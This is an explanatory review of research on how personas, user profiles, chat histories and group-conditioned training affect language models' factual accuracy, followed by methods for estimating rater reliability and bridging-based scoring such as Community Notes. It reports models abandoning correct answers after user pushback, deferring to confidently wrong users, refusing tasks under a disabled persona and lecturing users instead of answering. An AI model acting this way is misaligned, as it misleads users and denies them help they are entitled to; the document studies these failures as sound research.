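Most of the evidence on labels comes from personas, which are short descriptions of a person that a developer adds to the prompt. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four language models 19 personas, such as a religious person or a lifelong Republican, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5, the model they studied most closely, scored 33% lower in relative terms as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one.

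Refusals accounted for 58% of the disabled persona's errors. The model wrote, for instance, that a physically disabled person could not do mathematical calculations, although it rejected that stereotype when the researchers asked about it directly. Other errors were harder to notice. The model was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter on college mathematics questions that it attempted under both personas. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes made little difference. Making the persona an expert, such as a physically disabled historian for history questions, helped much more, but a developer can't do this without knowing the subject in advance.

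No group's votes were used to create these personas, so the errors can't be misconceptions inherited from a group. One of the three prompts included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encouraged the model to guess what such a person would not know. A chatbot that knows a user's background is supposed to answer that person, not imitate them.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones seem less sensitive. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared accuracy on questions about the culture of Nigeria's Igbo people with and without ten personas. Personas changed frontier models' accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Among smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, while Afrique-Qwen 14B, which had extra training on African material, scored 93.2% without a persona and five to six points lower with each one. A professor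 persona produced the largest gain, which the researchers attribute to more careful answers rather than added knowledge. *Persuasion at Play* (2025) found no significant differences between demographic groups in how often language models judged misinformation correctly.

Political labels had a clearer effect in *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025). The researchers told three models to act as a Democrat or a Republican and judge whether political news items were true. Republican personas were less accurate, and personas of both parties became less accurate after discussing the news with other personas from their own party. The prompt gave only the party's name, so the difference in accuracy between parties reflects what the models associate with each party and doesn't measure what real Democrats and Republicans believe.

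Persona labels can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) added a right-authoritarian label to persona descriptions, and all seven of their models moved in that direction on a political questionnaire. By contrast, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without a persona did not show humanlike motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they already favour. A partisan slant in a persona's answers is therefore more likely to come from the label than from the model's ordinary behaviour.

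A stereotype may not match the group's real errors. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes an experiment by Pratelli and Petrocchi in which models received personality profiles. The models only partly reproduced how people's susceptibility to misinformation varies with personality, so a label could miss some of the false beliefs that a group's members hold.

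### Training on a group's opinions

Training changes the model's parameters, so its effects can persist without any mention of a group in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four small open-weight models (two Qwen-2.5, one Llama and one OLMo). They aligned each one to 13 American groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status.

Applying three methods to every model and group gave 4 × 13 × 3 = 156 conditioned models. The simplest method put the group's name in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate replies arguing for the group's most common survey answer. DPO trained it to prefer those replies to ones arguing for other answers.

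The survey answers came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. A language model rewrote the questions as chat messages and wrote replies in favour of each possible answer. The researchers kept 1,065 questions for training and 265 for testing. Each party's training set contained 28,170 pairs. After DPO, the models favoured their group's most common answer on an average of 47% of test questions, up from 40%, so the training had a modest effect on their opinions.

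The factual tests contained no demographic information, and the fine-tuned and DPO models answered them without a persona. In one test, the researchers asked 1,002 questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They asked each question neutrally and in three other versions, in which the user suggested the right answer, doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one. In the other test, they asked 1,000 questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, and then asked for a final answer.

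For each measure, Zhao and colleagues calculated what share of the variation among the DPO models depended on the target group. They first removed average differences between the five categories, such as gender and income. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to estimate the share that chance alone would produce.

| Measure | Share linked to target group | Share with shuffled labels | p-value |
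|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 27.4% | 12.8% | 0.001 |
| Net accuracy lost after pushback | 32.0% | 14.7% | 0.010 |
| Accuracy lost when the user misleads the model | 14.8% | 11.3% | 0.215 |
| Accuracy change across all user suggestions | 25.3% | 21.5% | 0.304 |

The target group affected how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. There was no clear evidence that it affected how much accuracy the model lost when the user stated a false belief or doubted the right answer.

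After pushback, DPO models aligned to Democrats abandoned a correct answer on about 10% of questions, and those aligned to Republicans on about 13%. More than half of this gap came from Llama, where the figures were 18.5% and 25.3%. The gaps for the other three models were 1.1 to 2.4 points. For three of the four base models, accuracy was higher after pushback than before it, because the models corrected more wrong answers than they abandoned right ones.

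The training method also mattered. When the user misled them, the fine-tuned models lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy and the DPO models lost 5.1, although both methods used the same survey data. Llama was an exception, losing slightly more under DPO. A developer may therefore be able to reduce deference by changing the training method, without changing whose views the data contain.

Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between groups may come from randomness in training. More importantly for factual labels, the training replies argued for opinions rather than false factual claims. The researchers also didn't measure plain accuracy. Each factual measure compares a model's answers before and after the user says something, or with and without a user's suggestion, so a misconception that made the model wrong from the start would not show up as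 lost accuracy. It could even make the model look less sycophantic, because the model would have no correct answer to abandon.

Even so, the study hints at how a learned belief might spread. The researchers also had the models reply to forum posts about personal conflicts. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital and then clashed with his supervisor over his lunch break. A Democrat-aligned model excused him, while a Republican-aligned one stressed workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often answered yes and Republicans no. The resemblance doesn't prove that the question caused the different replies, but if opinions carry over to related situations, false beliefs may too.

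### When the user is wrong

Zhao and colleagues' factual tests gave the model no information about the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether a model defers more to users when it has a description of them. They created 500 user profiles by randomly combining demographic details, personality traits and levels of intelligence.

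The researchers then gave nine models 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with ten options. In every prompt, the user claimed to believe strongly in a randomly chosen wrong answer. The personalised version also included a profile.

| Average loss of accuracy | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14 points | 15 points |
| Law | 15 points | 16 points |

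The models lost a lot of accuracy when a user was confidently wrong, but adding a profile made little further difference. In philosophy, eight of the nine models showed no significant change in how often they agreed with the wrong answer. In law, seven showed no significant change, and Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the wrong answer less often when it was given a profile (57.2% of the time instead of 67.8%).

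The wrong answers were random, so they had no connection to the profiles. The test therefore couldn't detect a model that agrees with a false belief more readily when it fits the user's group. Such a model might reply differently to a Democrat and a Republican who deny the same election result.

Profiles had more influence on debatable questions. In short debates, an AI judge rated the personalised reply as more open to the user's view than the generic one 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Kelley and Riedl also gave one model several kinds of extra text before the user disagreed with it. Demographic details alone made its reply the more open one 83.5% of the time, almost as often as a full profile (84.5%), while a passage about Washington, DC, had no effect (50%). But when users asked for advice, most models were more likely to challenge the assumptions behind the question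 if they had a profile.

The contrast between facts and debates raises a problem for politically charged facts. A model might keep its answer about who won the 2020 election if it treats the question as factual, but change it for a user whose profile suggests the opposite view if it treats the question as debatable.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) found that describing the user can reduce accuracy in other ways. Models did worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on the biomedical set PubMedQA when the prompt described the user as sceptical, credulous or adversarial. They also answered people with a basic reading level less accurately than advanced readers. This gap was particularly clear in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which often gave basic readers wrong answers or directed them to simpler material. Models were more accurate for low-authority users on SimpleQA, but for high-authority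 users on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Some replies were lectures to the user on critical thinking instead of answers. The model was not adopting the user's view, so a stereotype about what the user could understand explains these replies better than deference does.

### Errors induced by a user's history

Commercial chatbots increasingly personalise answers using past conversations instead of demographic labels. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a personalisation-induced hallucination as a case where a model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it.

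The PFQABench benchmark contains 500 personal questions that a model can answer only from a user's history and 500 factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers chose factual questions that resemble the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them. They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with four ways of supplying the history. Average factual accuracy across the 12 combinations was 24%. In a separate test, factual accuracy fell as the prompt included more history.

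They also developed a repair, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), which changes the model's internal calculations while it answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Write h for the hidden state without the user's history and h + v for the state with it, so that v is the change the history causes. The repair then has three steps:

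1. Before deployment, the developer finds the layer at which the history most affects the probability of the correct answer.
2. At that layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that the history is interfering with a factual answer.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the system subtracts v, which restores the hidden state the model would have had without the history.

This hard version removes all personalisation whenever it acts. A soft version moves the hidden state slightly towards states typical of correct factual answers, or away from them when the history seems useful. The mixed version uses soft steering below the threshold and hard removal above it.

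| Average over 12 combinations | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 24% | 36% |
| With soft steering | 29% | 36% |
| With hard removal | 79% | 31% |
| With the mixed version | 79% | 35% |

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often this problem occurs in ordinary use. The researchers chose confusing questions and prompted the personalised models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it. The history didn't contain the facts, so some errors may come from following that instruction. The classifier's task was also easy, because its training examples were factual questions whose answers the history had made worse and personal questions whose answers it had improved. It could therefore succeed largely by telling factual questions from personal ones.

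Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learners, using small language models as students and larger models as teachers. The students asked the teachers about facts they didn't know. Students with personalised teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with ordinary teachers, and the mixed repair improved accuracy by 7.0%. But the researchers prompted ordinary teachers to explain the answer step by step to a beginner and personalised teachers to answer concisely from the chat history, so some of the gap may come from teaching style. The study also included no human learners.

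A similar repair would be less reliable for inherited misconceptions, because subtracting v helps only if the model would otherwise have been right. Suppose a developer removes the group label from a model trained on the two-question example, and the model falls back on the pooled votes. Everyone then gets the false answer to question 1 and the true answer to question 2. This corrects group B's error on question 2 but leaves group A's error on question 1. It also introduces an error for group B, whose own votes had got question 1 right.

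### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a group-conditioned reward model on factual labels. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that did so on questions where the groups' misconceptions were already known. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, but they reward the correct answer for every group instead of using the groups' own votes. The division between research fields may help explain the gap. According to *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), persona studies typically measure opinions, reasoning or how faithfully a model plays its role, while misinformation studies focus on accuracy or belief.

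A reward model conditioned on rater group may or may not learn each group's misconceptions. It will learn them if it fits each group's votes closely. But it starts from a language model that has already learned many facts, and on most ordinary questions every group's votes will favour the true answer. The reward model might therefore learn that all groups prefer true answers and fail to learn the exceptions, especially if each misconception appears in only a few training pairs.

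To find suitable questions, researchers could survey large samples from at least two groups about claims with independently checked answers, and look for questions on which most members of one group, but not of the other, believe the same false answer. They should also include questions that both groups usually get right and some on which both share a misconception. The larger BeliefSim dataset has roughly the right form, but its 100 claims are too few. If accuracy is near 50%, an experiment needs about 390 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Using the same questions in every condition could reduce that number.

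The researchers would also need to record how the language model answers each question before training. They could then see whether a group's votes introduce errors into answers that were right, and whether a well-informed group's votes correct answers that were wrong. Without questions the model initially gets wrong, the experiment would measure the potential harm of group conditioning but not its potential benefit.

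Raters from each group would then compare a true answer with a false one of similar length and tone, and say which was correct. The researchers could use these votes to train and compare several models.

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Pooled votes, no group label | The accuracy of an ordinary reward model trained on the same votes |
| Each group's votes with its real name | The full effect of group conditioning |
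| Each group's votes with a meaningless code | The effect of the votes without any stereotype |
| Each group's votes with the other group's name | Whether errors follow the votes or the name |
| Votes from randomly formed groups | The effect of splitting the data, whoever the raters are |
| The group's name in the prompt, no training on votes | The effect of a stereotype alone |

Zhao and colleagues propose randomly formed groups as a control in their own research, because properties of the data other than group identity might explain their results.

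The test questions should include reworded training questions, new questions that depend on the same false beliefs, and questions about unrelated facts. Each should appear in a neutral version, one in which the user states the group's misconception, and one in which the user states some other false answer. An inherited misconception should appear even in the neutral version. If the researchers swap the group names, it should appear under the name now attached to the votes that contain it, while a stereotype should stay with the original name. If the problem is general deference, errors should appear mainly after the user states a belief, and the model should accept an unrelated false answer about as readily as the group's misconception.

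In question 1, most of group A chose the false answer and most of group B chose the true one. If the names were swapped, group B's votes would be labelled "group A". If the model then gave users labelled "group A" the true answer, the votes would have influenced it more than the name, while a false answer would mean the name had more influence.

The researchers should train each model several times and test the reward model separately from the final language model. A reward model might learn a misconception that never reaches users because the drift penalty is strong. If the group-conditioned language models proved no less accurate than the pooled one, the researchers would also have to rule out that the conditioning had failed, by checking that the group-conditioned reward models predicted each group's votes better than the pooled reward model did.

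## Estimating which raters are right

A developer who wants every user to get the same true answer can treat disagreement as evidence about whom to believe. If one rater has usually been right and two others have often been wrong, the first rater's vote may deserve more weight than the other two votes combined. But preference datasets rarely include verified answers, so the developer has to estimate the raters' accuracy and the true answers at the same time.

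### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It is a latent truth model, which infers the unobserved true answer to each question together with each rater's reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities whose entry C_tk is the chance that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. For example, a rater who avoids taking sides has a high chance of giving the label "tie" whatever the true label is.

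Write π_t for the share of questions whose true label is t. The method alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Estimate the answers. The probability that a question's true label is t is proportional to π_t multiplied by C_tk for every rater who judged it, where k is the label that rater gave.
2. Estimate the raters. Each rater's C_tk becomes the share of questions with true label t to which the rater gave label k. Since the true labels are uncertain, each question counts in proportion to its probability from step 1. The new π_t is the average of those probabilities.

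A developer can use the majority vote as the first guess at the answers and then repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing. No round can make the observed votes less probable, so the procedure converges, but a different first guess may lead to a different solution.

When there are only two possible answers, shown in shuffled order, each rater can be described by a single number, their accuracy a. Each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy chooses the true answer and two raters with 60% accuracy choose the false one. The first vote multiplies the odds of the true answer by 9, and the other two each divide them by 1.5. This leaves odds of 4 to 1 for the true answer, so the one correct vote outweighs the two wrong ones. A vote from a rater with 50% accuracy has no effect, and a vote from a rater below 50% counts as evidence against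 the chosen answer.

Multiplying the factors together assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Misconceptions violate this assumption and those of Condorcet's theorem.

### Adding reliability to the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model can also include a reliability number for each rater. In the version used by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, the chance that rater s prefers answer 1 is

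P(rater s prefers answer 1) = σ(β_s(r₁ − r₂))

where β_s lies between −1 and 1. If answer 1's reward is higher by 2, a rater with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, one with β = 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. A rater with β = −1 chooses it only 12% of the time, so the model can learn from that rater by reversing the votes. Fitting again alternates between the raters and the items, although here the items have rewards instead of true or false labels.

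The researchers tested this on two datasets where the correct answers were known independently of the raters. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people looked older. The new method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the other, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, did slightly better on the passages, at 70.0%.

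These gains are small, perhaps partly because the makers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test pairs. The benefit was clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. Some answered at random, some always picked the same side of the screen and some deliberately gave wrong answers. Methods that estimated reliability held up best, while the ordinary model's rankings became much worse. But spam is easier to detect than a misconception, because random clicking produces no consistent alternative answer.

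In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied a related idea to simulated robots learning to walk or run. Simulated raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, compared pairs of movements. The researchers measured how each rater's votes varied with everyone else's and gave the most weight to raters whose votes fitted the common pattern. In most cases, the robots learned better from these weighted votes than from majority votes, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others.

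The method assumes that most raters share the correct goal. It can also identify a minority that consistently votes differently, and Chhan and colleagues suggest this could help developers serve people with different aims. On factual questions, that minority might be the raters who know the answer, but developers couldn't tell this from the weights alone.

A more direct approach would be to model what raters know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's judgments are likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in knowledge and other limits. In a setting where unreliable feedback was likely, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than those from existing methods. This is closer to what is needed for factual labels, because a rater who lacks knowledge can lose influence even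 when they agree with everyone else.

### Reliability weights in language model training

Two recent methods estimate reliability while preparing or carrying out the training of a language model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each individual label is correct. Let p be the probability that the language model currently assigns to the rater's choice being the better answer, and let η be the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

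w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training puts weight w on the rater's choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice. If η is 0.7 and the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% chance of being better, w is 0.21, so the opposite choice gets a weight of 0.79. The rater's new reliability is the average w over all of that rater's labels.

With MultiPref, whose training data identifies 227 raters, this improved DPO's results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges whether answers beat a set of reference answers. The win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a smaller Mistral model.

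Huang and colleagues run the Dawid-Skene procedure before training and replace the majority label with the inferred one. They also give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised their Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 38.3% and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. With the weighting but without the reliability estimates, the Llama model scored 42.5% on Arena-Hard, worse than with ordinary DPO.

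Much of the effect may come from discarding pairs. The procedure classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, and the researchers dropped all ties from training. Dropping ties makes sense when two answers are equally helpful, but if one is true and the other false, a tie is the wrong label, and dropping the pair also discards the votes of the minority who were right.

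The researchers' second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so they used each rating's position in the record instead. "Rater 3" could therefore be many different people. Scores still improved in most tests, but the estimated reliabilities can't show which individuals were well informed.

Both groups of researchers measured general answer quality, and Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Neither experiment shows whether the methods recovered the correct label on questions of fact when only a minority of raters had chosen it.

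### Five raters who share a false belief

An invented example shows how reliability estimation can go wrong. Five raters answer ten questions, each with one true and one false answer. All five are right on four questions. On the other six, three raters share a false belief and the other two know the truth.

The developer starts from the majority vote, which is right on four questions and wrong on six. The developer adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rater's record so that no estimate is exactly 0 or 1.

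| | The three raters with the false belief | The two correct raters |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Estimated accuracy | 11/12 = 0.92 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The model then uses these estimates to judge the answers. On each of the six disputed questions, three raters chose the false answer, and each of their votes multiplies its odds by 11, giving 1,331 to 1. The other two raters chose the true answer, but because their estimated accuracy is below 50%, each of their votes multiplies the false answer's odds by 1.4. Their correct votes therefore raise those odds to about 2,600 to 1.

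Further rounds barely change these numbers. The model ends up 99.96% confident in the six false answers and 99.85% confident in the four true ones, on which everyone agreed. Chhan and colleagues' weighting has the same problem. If the order of the answers is balanced, it gives the two correct raters negative weights, half the size of the positive weights it gives the other three.

Huang and colleagues' extra weighting would reduce the damage a little by lowering the influence of disputed pairs, but the language model would still learn all six false answers. With their standard formula and the estimates above, each false label would have a training weight of 0.61, compared with 0.88 for each true one.

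Changing the starting point isn't enough to correct the error. If the developer first assumes that the two dissenters are right, the same procedure reaches the true answers, with estimated accuracies of 0.90 for the two and 0.41 for the three. But the observed votes are nearly 400 times as probable under the false solution, so a developer who compared the two solutions by fit would choose the wrong one. More questions with the same pattern would increase that ratio.

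A related ambiguity affects models with signed reliabilities, such as the one by Shejole and colleagues. Reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's reliability leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that reliable raters outnumber those who are consistently wrong. When this was true in the paper's simulations, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. The assumption is false for the six disputed questions in the five-rater example.

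The same failure occurs in the two-question example. At least ten of the 100 raters voted with the majority on both questions, since 55 + 55 − 100 = 10. With the same smoothing, their estimated accuracy is 0.75, so each of their votes multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 3. Raters who opposed the majority both times can only raise those odds, and the remaining raters don't affect them. The odds of the majority's answer are therefore at least 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, on both questions, even though the majority's answer to question 1 is false.

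Cao and colleagues' method also uses the language model's own knowledge. Suppose the model gives the true answer a 95% probability on all ten questions in the five-rater example, and every rater starts with a reliability of 0.9. After one full update, the two correct raters have a reliability of 0.99 and the other three 0.59. But if the model is 95% confident in the six false answers, the two correct raters fall to 0.59 and the other three rise to 0.99. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels. The method can therefore correct misconceptions that the language model doesn't share, but it reinforces those the model has learned.

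### Questions with known answers

The most reliable fix is to include some questions whose answers the developer has checked. Many labelling platforms already test workers this way, according to Shejole and colleagues, who sought an alternative because test questions cost money and are often unavailable. Crowd-BT also needs test questions to set its initial estimates of each rater's reliability.

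In the five-rater example, the developer could supply the correct answers to some questions and let the procedure estimate the rest. If the developer supplies only one of the six disputed answers, the procedure still chooses the false answer to the other five questions. With two supplied, the correct raters' estimated accuracy gradually rises above the others', and the procedure corrects the remaining four answers.

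Knowing the answers to all four easy questions would not help the developer tell which raters are right, because every rater answers them correctly. The test questions must include some that raters with the relevant misconception are likely to get wrong. To find such questions, the developer must either suspect where misconceptions are or check a random sample large enough to find some.

The test also has to match the subject, as it does when a developer chooses a jury. In the two-question example, both groups would score 50% on a test split equally between the two subjects, so nobody's vote would count.

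A test must also be long enough to be informative. For a rater with 60% accuracy, the score on a 20-question test has a standard error of 11 percentage points. At the earlier estimate of $7.50 per claim, checking both answers to 20 questions would cost about $300, but every rater could take the same test. The time raters spend answering questions that the developer has already settled may cost more.

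### The surprisingly popular rule

The "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec and colleagues selects the answer that gets more votes than raters, on average, predicted. It works on a single question, without an answer key or a record of past votes.

Suppose the raters expect, on average, that 70% will choose the false answer to question 1, but only 55% do. The true answer gets 45% of the votes when raters expected 30%, so it wins despite being in the minority.

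The reasoning behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Let a be the share of people who choose a certain answer when it is false, and let b be the larger share who would choose it if it were true. Raters know both shares but not which world they are in. A rater who thinks the answer has a probability p of being true will predict that its share of the vote is

pb + (1 − p)a

The predicted share is greater than *a* whenever *p* is above zero. If the answer is false, its real share is *a*, so it gets fewer votes than predicted. If it is true, its real share is *b*, and it gets more votes than predicted.

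The same reasoning gives different answers to the earlier questions about Philadelphia and Columbia, although two thirds of people vote yes on both. In the model for Philadelphia, people predict on average that 81% will vote yes. Fewer do, so the rule correctly selects no. In the model for Columbia, the average prediction is 42%, so the rule correctly selects yes.

Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal raters and a large enough sample, the rule always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. Ideal raters reason by Bayes' rule, share the same background information and know how people would vote in each possible world. A further theorem extends the result to questions with several possible answers. The selected answer can still be false if all the available evidence is misleading.

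### Tests of the rule

The original experiments covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions diagnosed by dermatologists and the market prices of artworks. The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. One reason may be that people predicted a nearly even vote on most of the general knowledge questions, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

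On the 290 questions for which the researchers measured confidence, the rule made 24% fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence. It made 22% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The artworks show how widely shared knowledge can mislead a vote. Art professionals know that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each person relied on the same background fact, so the vote counted it repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price range when only about 25% of the panel chose it.

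Later tests were less favourable. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues registered their plans in advance, had people predict sports results and American elections, and gave each person a knowledge test.

| People making predictions | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
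| Football, top fifth on the knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, high scorers on the knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, a knowledgeable group | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small, and forecasting differs from recalling a fact because nobody knows the result of next week's game, so there may be no informed minority to find. Still, the rule did best among people with tested knowledge and worst, relative to majority voting, among people who merely described themselves as experts. A knowledge test may therefore be useful even for a rule that doesn't formally need one.

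### When predictions mislead

The rule depends on informed raters knowing that their knowledge is uncommon. Suppose the 55 raters with the misconception on question 1 expect 80% of people to agree with them. The true answer wins only if the 45 correct raters expect, on average, less than about 76% to agree with them. If they also expect 80%, the predicted share for the true answer is 0.55 × 20% + 0.45 × 80% = 47%. The actual share is only 45%, so the false answer wins.

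People who know that a popular belief is a myth often also know that it is popular, which should help in estimating which raters are right about famous misconceptions. But a group that hears only from its own members may not know that others disagree.

The rule can also overturn a correct majority. On question 2, 55 of 100 raters choose the true answer. If they expect 80% of people to agree with them, and the 45 mistaken raters expect 70% to agree with them, the average predicted share for the true answer is 57.5%. That is above the actual 55%, so the rule selects the false answer. The same can happen in the earlier election case. If raters expect 20% of people to reject the answer naming Biden and 30% do, the false answer is surprisingly popular only because raters underestimated how common the false belief was.

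Raters can also manipulate the result by voting for the answer they want to win and predicting that few others will. To reward honesty, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for answers that prove more common than expected.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a voting system that uses predictions but needs no payments. Some voters always favour one option, while the preferences of the rest depend on the facts. The system finds the option that most voters would prefer if they were fully informed, and no group of voters can gain more than a little by coordinating their lies. However, everyone must know what share of voters belongs to each type, and the researchers prove that no such guarantee is possible otherwise. The system also wouldn't protect a factual label if most raters wanted the false answer to win regardless of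 the evidence.

### Rankings and preference data

Some preference datasets begin with rankings of several answers. The original rule would require raters to predict how common every possible ranking will be, and four answers have 24 possible rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the rule to each pair of items and asks for simpler predictions, such as which item most people will put first.

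They tested this with 720 people, who ordered countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Individual votes were about as accurate as random guesses, and so were the predictions, but combining the two produced much more accurate rankings. When people gave full rankings for both, the rule beat all the conventional voting methods tested. If a survey can ask for only one detailed response, the results favour a simple vote and a detailed prediction over a detailed vote and a simple prediction. The method needed 15 questions with known answers to tune how it converted people's rough predictions into probabilities.

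In later work with 432 participants, Hosseini and colleagues reconstructed rankings of 36 items from judgments on five items at a time. Their statistical model classed fewer than 20% of participants as experts, yet the rule still did better than ordinary voting methods. They also show that recovery becomes impossible if there are too few experts or everyone else's answers are too noisy.

No one seems to have used the rule to train a reward model yet. A developer would have to ask raters one more question per comparison while collecting the data, because nobody can reconstruct the predictions from existing votes.

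The rule would be less dependable with small panels. With four raters on question 1, and an average prediction of 30% for the true answer, the rule selects the true answer whenever at least two of the four choose it. It is therefore right 61% of the time, compared with 42% for majority voting with ties broken at random. With 100 raters, it would almost always be right on question 1. Most preference datasets have panels closer to four raters than to 100, so a developer might do better to treat a surprising vote share as a reason to check the answer than as the final label.

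## Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Reliability estimates fail when a misconception is so common that the raters who hold it look dependable. Bridging scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another, without estimating who is right.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) write in *Bridging Systems* that bridging aims to increase understanding and trust across divides, not to make everyone believe the same things. Bridging therefore has no built-in connection to truth. On factual questions, its value depends on whether opposing groups make different mistakes.

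Suppose the majority in each of two groups is right on 70% of two-answer questions, and the groups err independently. They will agree on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²) and be right on 84% of those. Requiring agreement makes the approved answers more accurate, but it leaves the other 42% of questions undecided, even though one of the two groups is right on each of them. If the groups tend to make the same mistakes, the gain in accuracy is smaller.

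### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest deployment of bridging is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts or adding context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters with opposing viewpoints support it. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

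The core of the system is a formula that predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous ratings are in general.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's intercept, which measures approval that viewpoint does not explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

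The system estimates all of these from the ratings, without collecting information about anyone's politics. Raters who rate the same notes similarly get similar factors.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation for a single note as fitting a straight line. The horizontal axis is the rater's factor, and the vertical axis is the rating minus μ and i_u. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, and its height at zero is the note's intercept. The basic rule is to show a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, though X applies further checks.

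If only one side rates a note, many different lines fit the ratings equally well, and the choice among them depends on penalties that keep the estimates small. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 on squared intercepts and 0.03 on squared factors, so the total penalty is lowest when the factor accounts for most of the one-sided support.

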